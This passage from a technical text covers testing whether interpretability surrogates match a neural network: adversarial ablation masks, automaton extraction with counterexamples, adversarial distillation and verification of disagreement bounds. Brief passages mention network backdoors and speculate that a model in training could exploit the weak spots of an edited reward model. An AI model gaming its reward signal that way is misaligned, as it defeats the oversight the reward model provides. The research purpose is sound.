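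### Choosing the ablation by gradient ascent

The tests so far replace every component outside the circuit at once. If those components don't matter, replacing any subset of them should also do no harm, which is a much harder condition to meet.

Suppose the original network's preference for "Mary" is 4, and two components outside the circuit add 3 and −3 to it. Setting both to zero leaves the preference at 4 because their effects cancel, so the circuit passes. But setting only the first to zero gives 1, and setting only the second to zero gives 7, so the joint test misses both effects.

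Random sampling rarely finds the worst combination when there are many components. Suppose there are 100 pairs of components, and each pair contributes +3 and −3. If each component's mask is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the errors have random signs and mostly cancel, so the total error is typically about 12. An adversary who keeps every positive component and removes every negative one produces an error of 300.

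Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this adversary into a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. They split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 simple pieces called *subcomponents*. A separate network estimates each subcomponent's *causal importance* $g$ at every token, from 0 (the tester can remove it) to 1 (the output depends on it). On average, only 205 subcomponents have an importance above 0 at any token, and together they act as a circuit for that token.

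The mask for each subcomponent is

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. An important subcomponent always has a mask of 1, while an unimportant one can take any value that the adversary picks through $r$. The small remainder between the subcomponents and the real weights counts as unimportant, so the adversary can mask that too.

The adversary then uses the same projected gradient ascent as in a search over images, but adjusts the values of $r$ to raise the KL and clips each one to between 0 and 1. In the example with two cancelling components, masks of 0.6 and 0.5 put the preference off by 0.3. Gradient ascent moves the masks to 1 and 0, where the preference is off by 3.

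During training, the adversary takes only three steps on each batch of text and carries its values of $r$ over to the next batch. Bushnaq and colleagues worried that the decomposition might trap this adversary at a poor local maximum and so look more robust than it is. For evaluation, they started a new adversary on each batch and gave it more steps.

Under random masks, the decomposed model looked good. Its loss on ordinary text rose from the original's 2.71 nats per token to 2.84. Gradient ascent gave a different picture on a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens each:

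| Steps of gradient ascent | KL from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a KL of at most 10.8, with the original as the first argument. At 160 steps the masked model does worse than this, because it gives high probability to tokens that the original gives almost none. The KL is still rising at 320 steps, so the table doesn't show its maximum. Someone who stopped at 20 steps would have reported moderate disagreement, and the masked model's text still makes some sense at that point.

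### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition needs some robustness to adversarial masks but shouldn't have to be completely robust. To explain why it needs some, they describe a fake decomposition with one component for each training input. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own input, and is labeled important there and unimportant everywhere else. This decomposition is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network computes, but it matches the network perfectly on the training data if the tester removes all the unimportant components together. It fails when the tester leaves some of the other inputs' components on, because they interfere.

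This also matters for combining explanations. If one set of components explains the network on input A and another explains it on input B, explaining both inputs requires combining the sets. The combined set should still give the right output on each input, so adding B's components must not disrupt the output on A.

The argument against requiring complete robustness is that it can rule out reasonable descriptions of a network. Networks may pack more circuits into a layer than it has neurons, so that each unused circuit adds a little interference. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each shift a logit by 0.001 up or down at random. The total shift is typically about 0.1, which is harmless. An adversary who removes every circuit with a negative shift leaves a total of about 5. This changes the network's output drastically, even though it was reasonable to describe the circuits as unused.

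To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for every sequence in the batch. A mask tuned to the noise on one input should be useless on the others, so any mask that still raises the KL on the whole batch should reveal a systematic flaw. They suggest deciding how much robustness to require by considering which ablations people would actually perform to understand or edit the model, and on which inputs. They think the harm may be limited if an ablation nobody would perform breaks the model, or if one people would perform breaks it on only a few inputs.

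The noise argument applies to failures that come from tuning to a single input, but the adversary that reached a KL of 40.2 already had to use one set of values for all 128 sequences. By the researchers' own reasoning, much of that KL should be systematic. The values could still be tuned to that batch, because the adversary can adjust at least 38,912 numbers and the batch contains only about 65,000 tokens. Applying the same values of $r$ to new text would test this. If the KL stayed high there, noise would not explain the failure.

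The practical standard is also easy to interpret to suit oneself unless someone lists the realistic ablations beforehand. An optimizer may also find an ablation that nobody would choose by hand. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso describe a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training. If people edit the reward model based on a circuit, the model in training may find the situations where the edit fails. They call this speculation, but random masks don't simulate this kind of pressure.

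Two points make the result less damaging to Bushnaq and colleagues' method. First, several subcomponents may belong to one mechanism, and the adversary can switch off one and leave another on, which makes the test stricter than the claim requires. Nobody knows how much of the KL comes from this. Second, Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much higher robustness is possible, though they concede that their decomposition is less robust than they would like. However, they describe their adversary as relatively primitive, so a better one might do more damage in fewer steps.

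On this evidence, the decomposition holds up under random combinations of ablations, but not under every combination. Whether that is enough depends on how the decomposition is used. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of erasing a model's knowledge of biology by masking the subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. To test that edit, the adversary needs to control only those subcomponents' masks, and should search for texts on other subjects where the output changes most. For a small enough circuit, a verifier may be able to check all the allowed values instead.

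## Repairing the surrogate with the counterexamples found

A counterexample refutes the surrogate in its current form, and it also shows where the surrogate has to change. A tester can use this to improve the surrogate by running the search in a loop:

1. Fit a surrogate to the original's outputs.
2. Search the input domain for a counterexample.
3. Run both models on it to confirm the disagreement.
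4. Repair the surrogate.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when a search finds nothing or the budget runs out.

The simplest repair is to add the counterexample to the fitting data, labelled with the original network's output, and fit the surrogate again. This works only if the surrogate's form can express the correction. The word-list surrogate for film reviews adds up one score per word, so a positive score for "hardly" would fix "hardly dull" but make "hardly clever" look better than "clever". To get both right, the surrogate needs a new kind of rule, such as one that reverses the score of the next word. A tree may need another split, and a circuit may need another component. The tester can also leave the surrogate alone and narrow the claim about where it matches the original, for example by excluding reviews that contain negations.

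If the loop ends because a search finds no counterexamples, the last surrogate has passed one search. If the budget runs out first, it has passed none, because every search so far found a counterexample to the version it tested.

### Learning an automaton from queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks with a loop of this kind. Their learner is L\*, which Angluin published in 1987. L\* keeps a table in which each row stands for the beginning of a string and each column for an ending. Each cell records whether the network accepts the two joined. L\* treats two beginnings with identical rows as leading to the same state of the automaton.

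Suppose, leaving letters aside for now, that the network accepts exactly those strings whose parentheses balance. L\* starts with one column, for the empty ending. The network accepts the empty string and rejects both `(` and `)`, so the two rejected strings have identical rows, and L\* proposes an automaton with one accepting and one rejecting state. Because the network accepts `()`, a closing parenthesis takes this automaton from the rejecting state back to the accepting one. The automaton therefore also accepts `))`, which the network rejects.

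L\* now adds a column for the ending `)`. The rows for `(` and `)` then differ, and the new automaton correctly classifies strings nested one level deep. It wrongly rejects `(())`, so L\* adds a column for `))` and a separate state for two open parentheses.

| Beginning | Empty ending | Ending `)` | Ending `))` |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | reject |
| `(` | reject | accept | reject |
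| `)` | reject | reject | reject |
| `((` | reject | reject | accept |

L\* has to find the ending of a counterexample that separates two states. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (2026) describes a method by Rivest and Schapire that does this with only about $\log_2 n$ membership queries for a counterexample of length $n$. The method cuts the string and replaces the part before the cut with a short string that leads the automaton to the same state. At some position, moving the cut by one symbol changes the network's output, and a binary search finds that position. A 24-symbol counterexample takes about five queries.

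### A second model of the network

L\* relies on the teacher to find counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues search for them by comparing the proposed automaton with a second one built from the network's internal state.

A recurrent network summarizes what it has read in a state vector, a list of numbers that it updates after every symbol. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of possible vectors into regions and treat each region as one state. The first vector to land in a region determines where that region leads on each symbol. The search then explores both automata together, shortest strings first, until it finds a conflict.

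Sometimes the proposed automaton and the network simply classify a string differently. The search returns that string as a counterexample.

In the other possible conflict, two strings reach the same region but different states of the proposed automaton. At least one of the two automata is then wrong, and running the network shows which. For example, the first automaton above rejects `)` but accepts `))`. If both strings lead to the same region, there is a conflict. The network rejects both, so the automaton is wrong about `))`, which is a counterexample.

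Suppose instead that the automaton for one level of nesting is under test and that `(` and `((` share a region. The automaton has them in different states because adding `)` to each gives `()`, which it accepts, and `(()`, which it rejects. The network also accepts `()` and rejects `(()`, so the automaton is right about these strings and the region is too coarse. The method splits the region and starts exploring again. To split it, the method fits a classifier that separates the new vector from the earlier ones, leaving room around the new vector for similar ones.

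The method makes a split only after two concrete strings show that it is necessary, and each split adds just one region. An older method by Omlin and Giles cuts every dimension of the state vector into equal intervals from the start. On the same networks, with two intervals per dimension and given 1,000 seconds, it often produced more than 60,000 states and still covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

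Starting with a single region can make the two automata agree too soon on something trivial. Weiss and colleagues therefore check one accepted and one rejected string at every equivalence query, and they make the first split much finer than the others. They also always return the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often enlarged the automaton without adding anything general to it.

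### Guided and random search on balanced parentheses

They tested the method on two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, trained to recognize balanced parentheses mixed with the 26 letters. Each network classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. The 400-second run on the GRU followed the pattern of the worked example. The first counterexample was `))`, the next was `(())`, and each later one added one more level of nesting to the automaton.

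They repeated both extractions with random sampling in place of the guided search, trying up to 1,000 strings of each length.

| Network | Search | Agreement with the network on its training strings | Deepest nesting learned | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | guided | 99.98% | 8 | 10 |
| GRU | random | 87.12% | 2 | 2 |
| LSTM | guided | 99.98% | 8 | 9 |
| LSTM | random | 94.19% | 3 | 3 |

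Random sampling did badly because balanced strings are rare. The only balanced six-symbol string nested three levels deep is `((()))`, and a random six-symbol string over this 28-symbol alphabet matches it about once in 482 million draws. On the LSTM, the guided search found `((()))` in 3.1 seconds. Random sampling took 231.5 seconds to find a 24-symbol counterexample that led to the same repair.

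This comparison is with uniform sampling, which is a weak baseline here. The training data came from a generator of balanced strings and small mutations of them, and test strings drawn from that generator would probably have reached deeper levels quickly. Still, the result shows that guided search can find these strings without anyone knowing in advance what kind of string to generate.

The guided search also found a string with unbalanced parentheses that the GRU accepts, even though the network classified all its training data correctly. The repaired automaton copied this mistake, as a faithful surrogate must, so it no longer described balanced parentheses even to a limited nesting depth.

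### What the extraction costs

Extraction is easy when a network has cleanly learned a simple rule. Weiss and colleagues also ran 54 extractions on networks trained on randomly generated languages, each with a 30-second limit, and 36 produced exactly the intended automaton. Many of the others ran out of time. In one group of three, the intended automata had five states and the extracted ones had 68, 59 and 115, although the extracted automata agreed with their networks on more than 99.7% of test strings.

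One extraction stopped too early, accepting a two-state automaton where the intended one had five states. Weiss and colleagues report only the average agreement for its group of three, which was 91–94%. If the other two automata were perfect, the two-state one agreed with its network on only about 73–81% of strings. The search had found no more conflicts, but that doesn't guarantee that the automaton matches the network. Weiss and colleagues suggest a finer first split when sampling shows that the automaton is too simple.

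Networks that have learned something irregular are much harder. Each network in the next table had reached 100% accuracy on both its training and test data.

| Language the network was trained on | States in the last automaton | Agreement with the network on its training strings |
|---|---|---|
| digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between them | 118 | 100% |
| simple lists in the JSON data format | 441 | 100% |
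| simple e-mail addresses | 134 | close to chance |

All three extractions ran out of time. Some other extractions produced more than 30,000 states when allowed to continue.

The e-mail network shows how a good search can still lead to a bad surrogate. Random sampling found nothing in 400 seconds beyond the example it was given. The guided search found seven more counterexamples, each in about eight seconds or less. Three of them, including `25.net`, are invalid addresses that the network accepts. But the repaired automaton was useless as a description of the network. Someone deciding whether to trust this network would learn more from the counterexamples than from the surrogate.

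Weiss and colleagues interpret a large automaton as a sign that the network has learned something complicated. This is reasonable, because the method adds a state only when a concrete string requires it. But they also name L\*'s intolerance of noise as a limitation, and a few scattered errors in a mostly regular network can make the automaton grow.

### Extraction from transformers and beyond automata

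Transformers have no state vector carried from one symbol to the next. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracts the automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider the intermediate network redundant. The intermediate network also makes the loop less trustworthy, because the search checks counterexamples against it rather than the transformer, so its mistakes pass into the automaton unnoticed.

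Adriaensen and Maene applied the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the transformer, using the activations just before its last layer as the state vector. They trained small one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For five of their seven languages, all three extractions recovered the intended automaton in 0.3 seconds or less.

An extracted automaton can match the intended one exactly and still not be fully faithful to the network. One of these languages tracks a walker who moves left and right along three squares. Over the last ten positions of the test strings, the transformer gave the right square 95% of the time, so the extracted automaton, which was exactly the intended one, agreed with the transformer only 95% of the time.

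The gap was much wider on Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of ones. The transformers learned the rule only for short strings. Automaton and transformer agreed on average for about the first 18 symbols, but only 49.6% of the time at the last ten positions. Yet two of the three extractions ended within a quarter of a second without finding a conflict. Given that average, at least one of those two automata must have disagreed with its transformer at a quarter or more of the late positions. A search that starts from the shortest strings can finish before it reaches the length at which the models start to disagree.

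No finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses of every depth, since it would need a new state for each level. A surrogate with a stack avoids this limit because it can keep track of any number of open parentheses. An earlier method learns grammars for nested strings from recurrent networks, and *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) extends it to transformer language models.

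In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) give up the repair loop to handle networks with very large or even infinite alphabets. They extract automata from recorded runs alone, so their method gets no feedback from the network on the strings where the current automaton is wrong.

### Training the surrogate against a generator

If both models are differentiable, a tester can automate the loop with gradient descent. In *knowledge distillation*, a small network, the student, learns to imitate a large one, the teacher. The adversarial version adds a third network, the generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into inputs. With the teacher as the original $f$ and the student as the surrogate $g$, the objective is

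$$\min_{g}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[D\big(f(G(z)),\,g(G(z))\big)\Big].$$

Training alternates between one generator step that raises the disagreement between student and teacher and several student steps that lower it on the new inputs. Once the student closely matches the teacher on these inputs, the generator has to produce different ones. The teacher stays fixed, and the method doesn't need its training data.

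Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, used KL divergence as the score and took ten student steps for each generator step. On CIFAR-10, their student reached 83.7% accuracy without training on any real photographs, while the teacher reached 94.7%. On house numbers, it reached 94.1%, compared with 95.9% for a student trained on all 73,000 real images.

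*Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) compared students trained on different inputs by their accuracy on real test images.

| Images | Teacher | Student, real data | Student, generator | Student, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 67.7% | 1.5% |

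On the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the student learned almost nothing from random noise, scoring close to the 10% and 1% that guessing gives. The generator made up nearly all of the difference on CIFAR-10 and most of it on CIFAR-100.

Fang and colleagues describe the disagreement on the generator's inputs as an upper bound on the disagreement over the whole input space, which would mean that lowering the first is enough to limit the second. The bound holds only if the generator always finds inputs on which the models differ more than average, and a tester needs to know whether it does. The disagreement on the generator's inputs can also be low because the generator is stuck.

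Repair can get stuck when the slope of the score disappears as the student improves. Suppose the teacher considers two possible answers equally likely and the student's logit margin is off by $d$. The KL divergence is then about $d^2/8$, so its slope is about $d/4$, which shrinks to zero as the student gets closer. The absolute error $|d|$ has a slope of 1 however small $d$ is, so Fang and colleagues use the absolute difference between the outputs. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, where the student reached 88.1% accuracy with the absolute difference between logits and 76.7% with KL.

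The absolute score can make training unstable. If the student learns too slowly, the generator drifts towards what Fang and colleagues call "abnormal" inputs, on which the two models give extremely different answers. They suggest using the logarithm of the score in the generator's objective, so that the generator gains less from making a large disagreement larger.

Truong and colleagues worked with a teacher that they could only query. They estimated the generator's gradient by nudging each image slightly in a random direction and measuring how the disagreement changed. With one direction per image, the student reached 85% accuracy after about 10 million queries, compared with 20 million for ten directions, because more of the queries went to training the student. However, when they reversed the estimated gradient at random half of the time, accuracy never passed 20%.

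### What the generator finds

The generator's images mostly look like noise or fine patterns to people, yet students trained on them do well on real photographs. Unrealistic counterexamples can therefore be useful for repair even if they are little help in predicting how a surrogate will do in practice. Micaelli and Storkey offer an explanation based on an experiment with two-dimensional inputs, in which the generated points gathered along the boundaries between classes, where the student was most likely to be wrong.

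To compare those boundaries, they started from real test images that teacher and student put in the same class, then changed each image step by step until the student put it in another class. At every step they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the new class. On house numbers, the average gap was 0.09 for the student trained against a generator and 0.64 for the one trained on real images. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were 0.22 and 0.68. The student trained on real house numbers was slightly more accurate, but its predictions diverged from the teacher's once the images were changed. The test follows only the student's boundaries, so it can't reveal places where the teacher changes its answer and the student doesn't.

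Researchers disagree on whether the generator explores widely enough. Fang and colleagues argue that its inputs will vary without an added incentive, because the student quickly learns a repeated input and the generator then has to find new ones. Micaelli and Storkey found that adding a reward for variety made the student worse. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) counts it as a weakness that the objective doesn't directly promote a mix of classes.

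Text is harder. *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020) reports that a plain text generator could produce only repeated, frequent tokens, and that training against it lowered the student's accuracy. Pre-training the generator and adding another term to its objective brought the student to 65.1% accuracy at judging how two sentences relate.

A student trained over such a wide range of inputs also copies the teacher's hidden faults. A *backdoor* is a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, that someone has trained a network to react to harmfully. *DHBE* (2023) uses adversarial distillation to produce a clean copy of such a network, and has to restrict the student to keep it from learning the backdoor too. Someone checking a surrogate's fidelity would want it to copy the backdoor, since a surrogate that leaves it out gives false reassurance.

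These students are all neural networks and are no easier to read than their teachers. The method also applies to readable surrogates that have gradients, such as circuits with adjustable masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues already train their decomposition against an adversary. Another way to repair a replacement layer is to retrain it so that a verifier can prove a tighter limit on its error. A small surrogate has much less capacity than a student network, though, so each correction is more likely to cause errors elsewhere.

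### Repairs that memorize

A repair can make the surrogate agree with the network on a counterexample without fixing the flaw that caused the disagreement. For the film-review surrogate, the extreme case is a rule that applies only to the sentence "The plot was hardly dull".

Weiss and colleagues found a subtler case in a network that had learned to recognize the digits 1 to 5 in order. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed the intended automaton, which has six states plus one for strings that have already broken the rule. The search took another 85 seconds to find a counterexample, `aca11`, which the network wrongly accepts. It then found twelve more in about 26 seconds, each a few letters followed by `11`. The network accepted four of these and rejected eight.

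The eight rejected strings were ones the intended automaton had also rejected. When the automaton learned to accept `aca11`, as the network does, it also began to accept strings such as `dnm11`, which it had previously classified correctly. The repairs were introducing errors about as fast as they removed them.

Search time can show whether a repair generalized or only memorized the counterexample. On balanced parentheses, the searches took longer as the automaton improved, from 1.1 seconds for the first counterexample to about ten for the last ones. When each repair captures something general, the next counterexample should be harder to find. If it turns up at once and looks like the last one, the repair probably didn't generalize. The tester can check this directly by making several variants of each counterexample and repairing with only half of them. If the surrogate then gets those variants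 right and the others wrong, it has memorized.

Giving the learner a pattern instead of a single input may help. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) has language models learn regular expressions from "clustered" counterexamples, each standing for many strings that fail in the same way. The method computes these patterns from the exact automaton of the target language, which nobody has for a neural network. A tester can instead approximate a pattern by changing parts of the counterexample and keeping the changes that preserve the disagreement. If the film-review models still disagree when "plot" becomes "ending" but not when "hardly" becomes "very", the pattern is "hardly" followed by a negative word.

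### Surrogates that grow too large to read

An automaton for parentheses nested eight levels deep has ten states in a regular pattern, so a person can see what it does. The 441-state automaton for JSON lists matches its network on every training string, but nobody can read it, so the repair has failed if its aim was to understand the network.

In the two-input example, with $g = x_1$ and $f = x_1 - 5\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1.86)$, adding the missing term to $g$ repairs the surrogate completely by making it identical to the network. The result is still easy to interpret with one hidden unit, but with a million, the surrogate would be no easier to interpret than the network.

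To notice early that repairs are making the surrogate too large, the tester can set a maximum size before starting and record the surrogate's size and disagreement rate after every repair. When the surrogate reaches the limit, it is better to stop and publish the remaining counterexamples as known exceptions. A reader can learn more from a ten-state automaton and a list of strings such as `25.net` than from an automaton with hundreds of states that covers everything.

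### A smaller maximum and a worse average

A repair can lower the worst error by spreading it over ordinary inputs. In the two-input example, suppose the only repair allowed is to subtract a constant from the surrogate. Subtracting 0.35 lowers the maximum disagreement from 0.7 to 0.35, because the surrogate is then 0.35 too high at the corner (1, 1) and 0.35 too low almost everywhere else. But the share of uniformly sampled inputs where the surrogate and the network differ by more than 0.1 rises from 0.72% to 99.7%.

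If the tester may add a rule, the surrogate can subtract 0.35 only where $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.86. The maximum error is again 0.35, the disagreement rate is 0.70% and the mean error falls from 0.0023 to 0.0017. This repair still introduces errors just inside the new region, where the surrogate used to be nearly exact and is now off by 0.35. The next search will probably return a point there.

This problem shows up only if the tester measures both quantities, so each repair needs a check on fresh real inputs as well as a search. To control the balance while refitting, the tester can minimize

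$$(1-\lambda)\,\overline{D}_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\overline{D}_{\text{counter}},$$

where the two terms are the average scores on ordinary inputs and on the counterexamples collected so far. Pooling 100 counterexamples with 10,000 real inputs gives $\lambda \approx 0.01$, which may leave the flaw in place. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each counterexample counts as much as 100 real inputs, and a small surrogate may bend to fit them. The right value depends on whether the claim is about the disagreement rate or the maximum.

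### Testing on inputs that the repair has used

A repaired surrogate's agreement with the network on the counterexamples used to repair it is not evidence that the two agree on other inputs, which is why Angluin's schedule draws a fresh, larger sample for each check. If the surrogate does well on the old counterexamples but badly on new inputs from the same kind of search, the repairs have overfitted to those counterexamples.

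The surrogate can also adapt to the search method. Repairs continue until one method finds no more counterexamples, so they remove the flaws that method is good at finding and leave the others. In adversarial distillation, a student's low disagreement with its teacher on inputs from the generator it trained against has the same weakness.

The final test of a repaired surrogate should use a method that played no part in the repairs. Weiss and colleagues built their automata from short strings, then compared them with the networks on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Adriaensen and Maene used 100-symbol strings to find the failure on Parity, which the search over short strings had missed. For a surrogate repaired by gradient search, the final test could be a random sample, a search over a generative model's inputs or a person trying to break it. If the tester uses a counterexample from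 this test for another repair, the test is no longer independent of the repairs, and the next version needs a new one.

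## Proving a limit on disagreement

A search can't show that the surrogate has no error worse than the ones it found, however long it runs. Ruling out a worse error takes a proof that covers every input in the domain. Verifiers can produce such proofs, though so far mostly for small networks, single layers or small regions of input.

### Bounds from both sides

Any input $x_0$ that the tester has run through both models gives a lower bound on the maximum disagreement, and a verifier gives an upper bound $U$:

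$$D(f(x_0), g(x_0)) \;\le\; \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} D(f(x), g(x)) \;\le\; U.$$

Suppose the largest disagreement found is 0.4 and the verifier proves an upper bound of 0.9. A claim with a tolerance of 0.3 is then false, a claim with a tolerance of 1 is true, and a claim with a tolerance of 0.6 is unresolved. A better search might find a larger disagreement, or a better proof might lower the bound.

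Verifiers usually answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the disagreement stays within $\delta$ throughout a region. They return a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, nothing. To find the smallest $\delta$ that their verifier can prove, Ladner and Althoff start at 100, halve $\delta$ after each proof and double it after each failure. Once the verifier has proved one value and failed on another, they try values in between. Running out of time isn't evidence of disagreement, so they use a separate gradient search to find a lower bound on the largest disagreement.

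People can check a counterexample without trusting the method that found it, but to accept an upper bound, they have to trust the verifier. Ladner and Althoff reduce this problem by using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to check the steps they added to an existing verifier. The existing verifier still has to be correct.

### Joining the two models

Most verifiers analyse one network at a time, so to bound the disagreement between the original and the surrogate, the tester joins them into a single network that gives both the same input and compares their outputs in a final step. Hadad and colleagues call this a *siamese encoding*.

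The simplest way to bound the joined network is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. In the earlier example, $g = x_1$ and $f = x_1 - 5\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1.86)$, where both inputs run from 0 to 1. The network's one hidden neuron receives $x_1 + x_2 - 1.86$, which lies between −1.86 and 0.14. Its output lies between 0 and 0.14, so five times its output lies between 0 and 0.7.

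If the tester bounds the models separately, $f$ lies between −0.7 and 1 and $g$ lies between 0 and 1, so the difference $g - f$ could be as large as 1.7. But that would require $x_1$ to be 1 in the surrogate and 0 in the original. When both models share the input, $x_1$ cancels:

$$g - f = 5\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1.86) \in [0, 0.7].$$

The difference at (1, 1) is 0.7, so the lower and upper bounds meet and the maximum disagreement is exactly 0.7.

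Interval arithmetic loses this kind of cancellation when a neuron lies between the input and the output. Suppose the original is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the surrogate is the straight line $0.5x + 0.25$, and $x$ runs from −1 to 1. The original lies between 0 and 1 and the surrogate between −0.25 and 0.75, so interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1.25 on their difference.

A better method replaces the neuron with a line plus a bounded error. On this range, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $0.5x + e$, where $e$ is between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the surrogate cancels $0.5x$ and leaves $e - 0.25$, which is between −0.25 and 0.25. This bound is exact because the difference is 0.25 at both ends of the range and −0.25 in the middle.

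In a larger network, every neuron that can be either on or off within the region adds an error of this kind. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the bound can end up far above the true maximum. The verifier can avoid them by splitting the region where a neuron switches, because the neuron is exactly linear on each side. However, splitting on 30 such neurons can create over a billion pieces. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so verifiers for large networks compute bounds that are correct but loose.

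### Models simple enough for an exact maximum

For some pairs of models, the tester can compute the maximum disagreement exactly without a verifier. Wei and colleagues developed methods for this while comparing models with trusted reference models. They call the input domain the *certification set*, and in their case studies it contains all points within a distance $r$ of known examples.

Two decision trees are the easiest case, because their disagreement is constant on each region where a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. The tester only has to compare the two outputs on each such region that intersects the certification set. Trees with 13 and 20 leaves have at most 260 of these regions.

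An additive model adds up one function per feature and may pass the total through an increasing function, such as the one that turns log-odds into a probability. A reference tree's output is constant within a leaf, so the largest disagreement there occurs where the additive model's total is highest or lowest. If the features can vary independently, the tester can find the highest total by maximizing each feature's function separately. With ten features of 100 values each, this takes 1,000 evaluations, while checking every combination would take $10^{20}$.

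Tree ensembles, such as random forests, combine the outputs of many trees. An input falls into one leaf of each tree, so the tester has to search over sets of leaves that all overlap, and there are usually too many to list. Wei and colleagues build these sets one tree at a time. For each tree not yet considered, they assume the worst leaf compatible with the leaves chosen so far. This gives an upper bound on the disagreement for every way of completing the set, and the search drops the set if that bound is below the largest disagreement found so far for a complete set. The search can stop at any time and still report a lower and an upper bound on the maximum disagreement.

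None of these methods applies to neural networks. Wei and colleagues prove that a general search, which only queries the models, converges to the maximum disagreement faster when both models are interpretable. When only one is interpretable, as with a surrogate and its original network, their guarantee is no better than for two black boxes.

A readable surrogate can still make a verifier's work easier. If the surrogate is a tree and the original outputs a single number, the tester can handle each leaf separately, as in gradient search. The verifier then only needs to bound the original's highest and lowest output in each leaf, without analysing the tree. A tree with 13 leaves requires 26 bounds.

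### What the largest deviations revealed

Wei and colleagues applied these methods to data on mortgage applications and personal incomes. They measured the difference between two models' predicted probabilities and examined the inputs where it was largest.

On the income data, they compared a decision tree with an additive model. Capital losses contributed most to the maximum deviation, and as the certification set grew, the losses at the inputs with the largest deviation converged to between $1,598 and $1,759. The additive model gave oddly low scores in this range, although people who report capital losses usually have high incomes. The low scores may be an artefact of training. Searching for large deviations revealed them without anyone having to inspect every curve in the model.

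On the mortgage data, the tree gave a low probability of approval to applicants whose debt payments took more than 52% of their income. The additive model was far more favourable to some of them because they had requested a preapproval. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction in these cases.

The additive model may be the better model at the largest deviation in the other direction. The tree gave every applicant in one leaf a 65.2% chance of approval, while the additive model gave much lower chances to those with low incomes, cheap properties and loans as large as the property's value. The tree was probably too coarse. Inspecting the largest deviations in a fidelity test likewise shows whether a surrogate has missed something that matters.

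The worst inputs also moved towards the edges of the allowed region. Income, property value and loan-to-value ratio reached the boundary of that leaf at $r = 0.1$, and the debt ratio reached it at 0.4. A tester without a verifier should therefore start some searches from the corners of the domain.

With random forests, the bounds were tight enough to show that the maximum deviation fell as the number of trees grew, perhaps because averaging more trees makes the model smoother.

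### Exact equivalence checks

Restricting a neural network's values can also make it simple enough to check exactly. In a *binarized* network, nearly all weights and activations are either 1 or −1. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues translate such a network exactly into a logical formula. Each neuron adds or subtracts its inputs, which are 1 or −1, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. This is equivalent to checking whether enough conditions on the inputs hold. For example, a neuron that subtracts its second input from its first and needs a total of at least −1 outputs 1 exactly when the first input is 1 or the second is −1.

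To test whether two networks are equivalent, the formula combines four conditions on an input $x$ and two labels $o_1$ and $o_2$:

$$\text{valid}(x) \;\wedge\; \text{net}_1(x, o_1) \;\wedge\; \text{net}_2(x, o_2) \;\wedge\; (o_1 \neq o_2).$$

The conditions require $x$ to be a valid image, the first network to give it the label $o_1$, the second to give it $o_2$, and the labels to differ. A SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample to the claim that the networks agree, and if the solver proves that none exists, they agree on every valid image.

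The formulas are large, so Narodytska and colleagues also split the network after its first block of layers. The solver picks a pattern of outputs for the first block and checks whether the remaining layers could produce a violation from it. If they can't, the solver finds which output values are responsible, which may be only a few, and rules out every pattern that shares them. This resembles repairing a surrogate with counterexamples, since each failed pattern eliminates many others.

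Their experiments tested whether small changes to an image can make one network give the wrong label, which is easier than checking equivalence. The network had five layers and classified handwritten digits, and the formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables. On digits with photographic backgrounds, the split method settled 191 of 200 images within five minutes each when every pixel could change by one level, and proved 138 of them safe. When pixels could change by five levels, it settled only 116 and proved four safe. An equivalence check would probably be much harder because it would involve two networks and every valid image.

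Researchers can now answer similar questions with verifiers for ordinary ReLU networks. For example, Teuber and colleagues tested pruned networks for ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence, and studies from 2026 apply the same idea to circuits and replacement layers.

### Circuits certified over a neighbourhood

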